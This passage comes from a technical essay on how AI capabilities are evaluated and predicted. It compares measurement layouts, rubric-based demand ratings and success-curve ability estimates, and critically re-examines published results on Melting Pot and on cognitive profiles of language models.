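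An earlier comparison by Trivedi and colleagues did hold out whole scenarios. They averaged each submission's score over all episodes of a scenario, fitted a different layout to 90 per cent of the scenarios, and repeated this three times. Their layout treated the four substrates as demands, alongside the tags for resident, visitor, defence and flexibility. The table gives the mean squared errors.

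| Submission | Average | Layout | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1, entry 3 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| Team 2, entry 6 | 0.070 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| Team 4, entry 16 | 0.071 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| Team 3, entry 12 | 0.063 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| Team 5, entry 8 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Team 8, entry 18 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Team 6, entry 10 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Team 11, entry 26 | 0.120 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
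| Mean of the rows | 0.055 | 0.026 | 0.013 |

The means here are calculated from the rows; the paper prints 0.042, 0.025 and 0.012. The layout beat the average for seven submissions and tied for one, but XGBoost had a lower error than the layout for all eight. XGBoost had an advantage because it learned from all eight submissions. Its training data often included other submissions' scores in a scenario that was held out for the submission being predicted, whereas each layout learned from only one submission's results. A fairer test would be to train a separate XGBoost model for each submission or hold out the same scenarios for all of them.

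Each test set contained only about five scenarios, so the individual figures are very uncertain. For Team 11's entry, for example, the earlier layout's error was a tenth of the average's, but the text of the later study lists that entry among those for which no model beat the average. Perhaps the substrates, which only the earlier layout included, predicted this entry's scores.

### Holding out new kinds of task

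*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between filling in missing results on known tasks and predicting results on new ones. Item response theory is mostly limited to filling in missing results, while a layout can predict the result on a new item once someone has recorded the item's features. Tests of a layout should therefore include items that differ in substance from those used to fit it.

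For Melting Pot, the split should at least keep all the blocks from a scenario on the same side. Leaving out one scenario at a time would take 51 fits per submission, or 1,326 in all. Similar scenarios should also be kept on the same side. In Clean Up, for example, two practice scenarios differ mainly in whether a visiting player who returns favours starts out "nice" or "suspicious", so results on one are easier to predict for a model trained on the other. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that a similar resemblance between the practice and final scenarios helped some contestants win with narrowly specialised agents.

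A harder test would fit the models to three substrates and predict the fourth. If a demand occurs only in the substrate left out, the training data contain no evidence about the matching ability, so the layout relies on its prior. The prediction should then be very uncertain, and the builder should report how often such cases arise. Another test would fit the models to scenarios that demand only one of reciprocity and convention following, then predict scenarios that demand both. This would test whether the effects multiply.

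When demands vary by degree, the builder can hold out a range of demand levels for testing. Suppose an agent has a capability of 5 and its pass rate follows the logistic curve exactly. Several models learn from many items, with equal numbers at each demand level from 0 to 4. They then predict performance on items with a demand of 7, where the agent's true pass rate is 0.12.

| Predictor | Predicted success at demand 7 | Expected Brier score |
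|---|---|---|
| Agent's average | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Decision tree | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Linear regression | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Logistic regression or layout | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The tree does badly because it repeats the pass rate from the hardest items in its training data. It would predict as well as the layout on held-out items with demands of 0 to 4. Logistic regression does as well as the layout in both tests, so a builder needs held-out items that combine several demands to show that the layout's structure helps.

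The layout could also do worse than the tree on this test. If the agent had a fallback strategy that passed 60 per cent of the hardest items, the layout would still predict a success probability of 0.12, and its expected Brier score would rise to 0.47, compared with 0.26 for the tree. Testing on a random split of the items with demands of 0 to 4 would not reveal this problem.

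## Measured features compared with rubric ratings

In Animal-AI, the configuration file supplies most of the demands that a layout needs, such as the distance to a reward. A history question has no such file, so the usual substitute is a *rubric rating*, a level that a person or a language model assigns to an item by following written descriptions.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere) and volume (how long a competent person would need). Each question also has a score for how hard its answer is to guess.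 *Nature* published the study in 2026, with a supplement that explains the calculations in more detail (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

Prunty and colleagues adopted the method with 18 capabilities and their own rubrics. In their rubric for theory of mind, solving a Sudoku alone is level 0, and inferring that a child who cries after dropping an ice cream wanted to eat it is level 1. Level 5 is a demand that only a small minority of people could meet.

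### What a level means

Anyone can check a distance of 20 metres, but a rubric level of 4 is harder to interpret. In the supplement, a level L question is one that at least one person in a group of 10ᴸ would answer correctly, with a chance above 95 per cent. For level 4, this means that about three people in 10,000 would answer correctly. Yet the preprint suggests that the Sally–Anne task may be level 4 for social cognition. In this task, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look. Most children can answer by about age five, so the levels can't be read literally as statements about the human population.

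Prunty and colleagues make no such claim for their levels, and they warn that level 4 on working memory and level 4 on theory of mind need not be equally demanding. Metres and seconds are not comparable either, but their different units make that obvious. Two ratings of 4 are easier to mistake for equivalent because they use the same number.

Measuring a task feature avoids raters' errors, but the builder of the measurement layout can still choose the wrong feature. For example, a reward's actual size may be the wrong measure of a task's visual demand, even if the builder records it exactly.

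A builder can test a rubric on items whose demands are known from how they were made. For example, the questions about a coin in a tin in a drawer have a known reasoning depth. The builder could give the rating model questions of depth two, four and six. If it rates them all at level 2, the rubric cannot distinguish between demands that may greatly affect the agent's performance.

### Do the raters agree?

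Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of five people, who first rated a sample of questions separately and then agreed on a level for each. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the agreed levels ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales and averaged 0.86, which is good evidence that the model applies these rubrics much as people do.

Prunty and colleagues instead compared ratings by two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, on about 19,500 questions. They dropped two capabilities because the models' ratings for them hardly correlated. The table shows these two and some of the 16 they kept.

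| Capability | Rank correlation | Ratings within one level | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.81 | 88% | yes |
| Object permanence | 0.54 | 85% | yes |
| Semantic memory (facts) | 0.47 | 85% | yes |
| Cognitive flexibility | 0.40 | 74% | yes |
| Working memory | 0.39 | 77% | yes |
| Mental simulation | 0.38 | 78% | yes |
| Attention and inhibitory control | 0.09 | 79% | no |
| Prospective memory (remembering to do things) | −0.03 | 82% | no |

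Prunty and colleagues defend the weaker correlations by noting that the raters were within one level of each other on at least 74 per cent of questions. This is little reassurance, because the two rejected capabilities scored higher on the same measure. When most ratings fall within two or three neighbouring levels, raters will often agree this closely by chance. Two language models may also misread a rubric in the same way, which only a comparison with people would reveal.

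They averaged the two models' ratings, reasoning that the models mostly differed in how they used the scale. Gemini, for example, gave higher ratings for semantic memory. The two models' ratings for that feature differ by 0.74 levels on average. If the whole difference is systematic, using one model's ratings instead of the average would move the capability estimate by about 0.37. This is as large as the posterior standard deviation for semantic memory, which is calculated as if the ratings were exact.

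Averaging also affected the eight merged capabilities, because each received the mean rating of its members. For example, a question rated 4 for planning and 0 for procedural memory, mental simulation and spatial navigation has a demand of only 1 for action planning, which combines the four. Taking the highest rating would have given 4. Semantic memory and object permanence were not merged, so averaging did not lower their high ratings.

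### Abilities from success curves

Zhou and colleagues do not fit all the capabilities together. They estimate each ability separately, in four steps.

1. For each level of the chosen scale, keep the questions at that level whose ratings on all other scales are no higher.
2. Calculate the share of these questions that the model answers correctly.
3. Fit a logistic curve to the shares, along with an imaginary point at level 20 where success is zero. This point carries half the total weight.
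4. Take the area under the curve from level 0 upwards as the ability.

For Llama-3.1-405B, about 3,800 questions pass the filter for natural science, and the model's ability in that area is 4.3. If a curve starts near 100 per cent, the area under it equals the level at which success falls to 50 per cent, so this model should answer about half the questions at level 4.3 correctly. For weak models, the area and the 50 per cent level differ. A curve that starts at 50 per cent and falls with a slope of 0.5 has an area of 1.4, although the model's success rate never exceeds 50 per cent.

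At the other end of the scale, ability estimates far above 5 depend heavily on the imaginary point at level 20. If a model's success falls only from 90 per cent at level 1 to 82 per cent at level 5, a least-squares fit gives an ability of about 8.5 with the imaginary point and about 14 without it. A measurement layout also has to extrapolate, but it relies on the prior and a fixed slope.

The curves have two advantages. Each level usually has the same weight, so adding thousands of easy questions does not raise the estimated ability. The calculation also uses only one model's results, so a model's scores stay the same when other models join the evaluation. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a LessWrong forum post that presents profiles of 21 models, lists this stability among the method's main strengths. The layout that Prunty and colleagues fitted lacks it because its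 agents share an intercept.

### One item set, two procedures

The difference between the procedures is easiest to see with an agent whose capabilities are known. Suppose its knowledge is 5 and its reasoning is 2, and its chance of passing an item that needs both is the product of its chances of meeting each demand separately. The battery has equal numbers of items at levels 1 to 5. Some need only knowledge, and the rest need knowledge and reasoning at the same level.

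Items that need both knowledge and reasoning stay in the knowledge curve, because their reasoning demand is no higher than their knowledge demand. When a system fails one of these items because of poor reasoning, its knowledge therefore appears lower.

| Items that need only knowledge | Pass rate at level 1 | Pass rate at level 3 | Pass rate at level 5 | Knowledge from the curve | Reasoning from the curve |
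|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

The agent is the same in every row, but its knowledge score more than doubles as the mix of items changes. Zhou and colleagues describe ability as invariant to the task distribution, which is true when the number of items at each level changes but not when the combinations of demands change. They acknowledge this in their supplement and warn that the abilities may be poorly calibrated when few items are pure.

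With enough results, a layout that multiplies the two chances would recover 5 and 2 from all three sets, because it can use the knowledge-only items to estimate knowledge separately.

But the layout's estimates depend on using the right rule to combine the margins. If the builder had averaged them instead, the knowledge estimate would still be 5, but the reasoning estimate would be about −1.3. Averaging lets strong knowledge make up for weak reasoning, so only extremely weak reasoning could explain the failures. The success curve needs no such rule and gets reasoning right in every row. It is fairly reliable for the skill that limits the agent but unreliable for other skills.

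If every item needed both skills at the same level, the curves would give 2.0 for each. The layout's posterior would have two peaks, one for weak reasoning and one for weak knowledge, which describes the results more accurately. A stricter filter, such as keeping only items whose other demands are at least two levels lower, would improve the curves but discard many items.

### How well the ratings predict

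Zhou and colleagues tested whether ratings can predict which questions a model will answer correctly. For each of 15 language models, they trained a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were the 18 ratings and the guessing number. For comparison, they trained another random forest on numerical summaries of the words in each question and fine-tuned a language model on the full text.

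The table shows the average *AUROC*, which is the probability that a predictor ranks a correctly answered question above a wrongly answered one. Predicting a model's average success rate for every question gives an AUROC of 0.5. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates.

| Predictor | AUROC, familiar tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
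|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on all ratings | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression on all ratings | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.79 | much lower |
| Random forest on word summaries | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.74 | much lower |
| Random forest on atypicality, volume and guessing only | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Formula using the ability profile | 0.76 | 0.11 | not reported | not reported |

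The ratings are evidently still informative on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the text-based predictors did badly. Unfamiliar benchmarks are a harder test than the random splits in the Melting Pot comparison, and this result is the best evidence that rubric ratings capture something real about difficulty.

The random forest's performance is much weaker evidence for the ability profiles, because the forest does not use them. In the last row, a simple formula compares each ability with the matching demand and averages the resulting probabilities. The formula ranks questions only slightly better than a random forest that uses only three features of each question, none of which is a cognitive ability, and the formula's probabilities are much less accurate. The abilities appear to have been estimated from the same questions, which should have helped the formula.

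The way the formula treats guessing may be partly at fault. It averages the chance of a correct guess with the other terms. That chance is zero for an open question, so the printed formula can't predict a success rate above about 0.81 on one, even for a model with unlimited abilities. A second version uses a geometric mean, which is zero if any term is zero, so it would predict certain failure on every open question. The code may handle zeros differently. In a layout, the chance of a correct guess should raise the predicted success when the abilities fall short, and a zero chance should leave the prediction unchanged.

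### Profiles of six language models

Prunty and colleagues combined the two approaches, using rubric ratings as the demands and joint Bayesian inference to estimate the capabilities. They profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI, the strongest of which was Gemini 3.1 Pro. More capable systems have since appeared, so the results do not describe AI in late 2026.

The table's columns give the posterior means for semantic memory (SM), social cognition (SC), language (L), information integration and control (IIC), episodic memory (EM), action planning (AP), instrumental reasoning about causes and uses (IR) and object permanence (OP).

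| System | Correct | SM | SC | L | IIC | EM | AP | IR | OP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 6.25 | 4.79 | 5.03 | 4.90 | 2.67 | 4.25 | 1.44 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 6.12 | 4.18 | 4.96 | 5.06 | 2.93 | 2.37 | 1.32 | 0.11 |
| o4-mini | 62% | 6.34 | 4.42 | 2.90 | 2.92 | 3.23 | 1.63 | 1.71 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 6.17 | 2.59 | 2.22 | 4.19 | 4.51 | 1.34 | 1.30 | −0.34 |
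| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 5.73 | 4.18 | 4.93 | 2.21 | 2.98 | 0.03 | 2.05 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 2.95 | 4.32 | 4.07 | 2.91 | 3.06 | 2.31 | −0.51 | 1.58 |
| Mean | 59% | 5.59 | 4.08 | 4.02 | 3.70 | 3.23 | 1.99 | 1.22 | 0.29 |

Prunty and colleagues conclude that these systems are strongest in knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning and in reasoning about actions and objects. They also find that the two Gemini 3 models stand out for planning and control. They did not check these six profiles against held-out results.

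Two of the averages are puzzling. Semantic memory averages 5.59, although only 7 per cent of questions are rated near 4 for it and none reaches 5. Object permanence averages 0.29, which suggests the systems almost entirely lack the ability, yet they correctly answered 45.8 per cent of the questions that need it.

### Semantic memory at 5.59

The semantic memory estimate is best read as a sign that factual knowledge rarely held these systems back. With the average capabilities in the table and an intercept of zero, the model predicts a 76.7 per cent success rate on a question with a demand of 2 for semantic memory, language and information integration and 1 for action planning and instrumental reasoning. Raising semantic memory capability by one level increases this by only 0.2 percentage points. If the question's semantic memory demand were 4, the increase would be about 1.5 points, so the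 estimate depends mostly on the roughly 1,350 questions with that demand.

The prior lowers the estimate, since 5.59 is more than three standard deviations above the prior's mean. A wider prior would have produced a higher figure. The posterior standard deviation of 0.37 describes the uncertainty under this prior, this pooling rule and these ratings. The battery had no questions at level 6, so we can infer little from that figure about how the systems would handle them.

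### Object permanence at 0.29

The pooling rule matters most for object permanence. If the question above also had an object permanence demand of 2, the margin for that capability would be 0.29 − 2, or −1.71, which alone would mean a 15 per cent chance of success. Under the soft minimum, the other five capabilities partly compensate, so the predicted success rate is 46 per cent, close to the actual 45.8 per cent for such questions. The low capability estimate is therefore compatible with the moderate accuracy.

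But they are compatible only under that rule. The next table shows what each rule predicts from an object permanence of 0.29, and the object permanence at which it would predict 46 per cent if the other capabilities stayed the same.

| Pooling rule | Prediction with object permanence at 0.29 | Object permanence needed for 46% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the margins | 76% | −7.5 |
| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | 46% | 0.3 |
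| Lowest margin only | 15% | 1.8 |

In a new fit, the other estimates and the prior would offset some of these differences. Still, the range shows that reasonable analyses of the same systems could produce values other than 0.29. Only the recovery study with simulated agents supports the choice of τ = 1.

The object permanence estimate measures how much worse a system does on questions that need object permanence than its other capabilities would suggest, not how often it passes them. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest estimate, 1.58, but the lowest overall accuracy. For the example question, the model predicts that adding the object permanence demand lowers Gemini 2.5 Flash's success from 47 to 45 per cent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has an estimate of only 0.27, predicted success falls from 86 to 48 per cent, which is still slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

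Something other than object permanence could cause the drop. The reported averages imply that the six systems scored about 66 per cent on questions without an object permanence rating, 20 points higher than on questions with one. If the rated questions come mostly from a few benchmarks that are hard for other reasons, such as long texts or strict answer formats, the model will wrongly attribute the errors to weak object permanence. This would be the same mistake as blaming platforms for a simulated agent's trouble with certain task types. Comparing questions with and without the rating within each benchmark would help rule out this explanation.

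### Which comparisons the profiles support

The average of all 48 estimates in the table is 3.01, almost exactly the prior mean of 3.0. This would be expected if the prior had set the general level of the estimates. That level cannot be separated from the shared intercept using these results. If the prior mean had been 4, the estimates would have been about 1.3 for object permanence and about 6.6 for semantic memory, but the predictions would have been almost the same.

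The standard deviations show the same influence of the prior. Under the prior, the average of 48 capabilities has a standard deviation of 0.8/√48, or about 0.12. The most precise estimates in the study, including most of those for object permanence, have standard deviations of 0.12 or 0.13. Nearly all of their reported uncertainty could therefore be uncertainty about the general level, and a wider prior would have made that uncertainty larger.

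The 5.3-level gap between the averages for semantic memory and object permanence depends on the rubrics, though not on the intercept. If the raters had placed every object permanence demand two levels higher, the estimates for that capability would have risen by nearly two levels, again with almost the same predictions. Averaging within merged groups may also have lowered the estimates for action planning and instrumental reasoning. The estimates for all six systems rely on the same rubrics and merged groups, so their similar profile shapes are weak evidence that the systems have similar strengths and weaknesses.

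Comparisons between systems on the same capability are much safer, because a shift in the rubric affects all of them equally. Gemini 3.1 Pro's action planning estimate is 4.25 ± 0.34, compared with 2.37 ± 0.15 for Gemini 3 Flash. That difference is about five times its standard deviation. The difference still depends on the pooling rule, so it would be worth refitting with a different τ before relying on it.

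### Demands written for people

Both sets of rubrics describe what a task demands of a person, but an AI system may solve the task in another way. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely on planning and practised procedures, while AI systems may often succeed by matching patterns in code they have seen. A high rating for planning demand would then lead to predictions of failures that do not happen, or to the inference that the system plans when it does not. They accept that their framework cannot resolve this problem on its own, and say that doing so requires comparison with how systems perform once deployed.

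Zhou and colleagues partly address this problem with the atypicality scale, which lets a predictor account for familiar questions that a model may have memorised. They also argue that human ratings are not a gold standard and that a rubric gains support when it predicts results. Accurate predictions do support a rubric, but they do not establish how a system solves a task. Tasks that are hard for people are often hard for AI systems too, and a rating can predict failure for that reason alone.

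Their results suggest that the same demand matters more for some systems than for others. Logical reasoning was the second most useful input for predicting the performance of Meta's Llama models, but not among the ten most useful for a group of small DeepSeek models. This evidence is weak because a random forest can use one rating in place of a related one.

Pairs of questions would test more directly whether a rating describes a demand on a system. A builder could take a story and add one character with a false belief, keeping the length and answer format the same. If the theory of mind rating rises by two levels but a system's success does not change, the rating does not describe a demand on that system. Control items in Animal-AI follow the same logic, which works equally well for measured features. For example, a robot that navigates by a stored map may find a reward 40 metres away as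 easily as one 10 metres away, in which case distance is not a demand on that robot.

Another worry is that language models rate the questions used to test language models. Prunty and colleagues reply that the rater only applies a rubric whose levels human experts defined. This is reasonable, but Gemini 3 Flash was both a rater and one of the six systems tested. If it gives low ratings to questions it can easily answer, its own profile could be distorted. Refitting the model with only GPT-4o's ratings would show whether this matters.

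### Choosing an approach

Rubric ratings take far less effort than measured features when the test already exists. Zhou and colleagues used 289,944 ratings, which would take a person about 2,400 hours at half a minute each. The same ratings can be reused for every new model. A reduced set of 6,179 questions gave nearly the same profiles, so testing each model can take less work too. Measured features take little effort when a program generates the items, but someone has to design that program for each domain.

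Raters can use one set of scales for questions about history, medicine and arithmetic, but they can rate only existing questions. Prunty and colleagues note that their text-based battery has little on long-term planning, perception or tool use, and that they tested models without the memory and software that deployed agents often have. A simulated environment can test some of these abilities directly, but only in the situations it simulates.

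The choice of demands and the choice of inference are separate decisions.

| Situation | Demands | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| The builder controls the environment and needs a limit in real units | measured | measurement layout |
| Someone wants a first look at where several models fail on existing text benchmarks | rubric ratings | success curves |
| Most items need several skills, and a decision depends on which one is weak | measured where possible, otherwise rated | measurement layout, fitted with more than one pooling rule |
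| Only forecasts for individual questions matter | rubric ratings | random forest or similar predictor |

For the second case, the builder should count the items at each level that need the chosen ability much more than any other. Where there are few such items, the curve gives a rough lower estimate of the ability rather than a measurement. For the third case, the builder can run separate fits on ratings from two raters. The difference between the resulting profiles shows some of the uncertainty that a single posterior leaves out.

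Many batteries can combine measured features with rubric ratings. For a reading task, a program can count the words in the text and the answer options, and the builder can set the depth of reasoning when generating the questions. Rubric ratings can then cover demands with no obvious unit, such as how much a question depends on understanding another person's beliefs.
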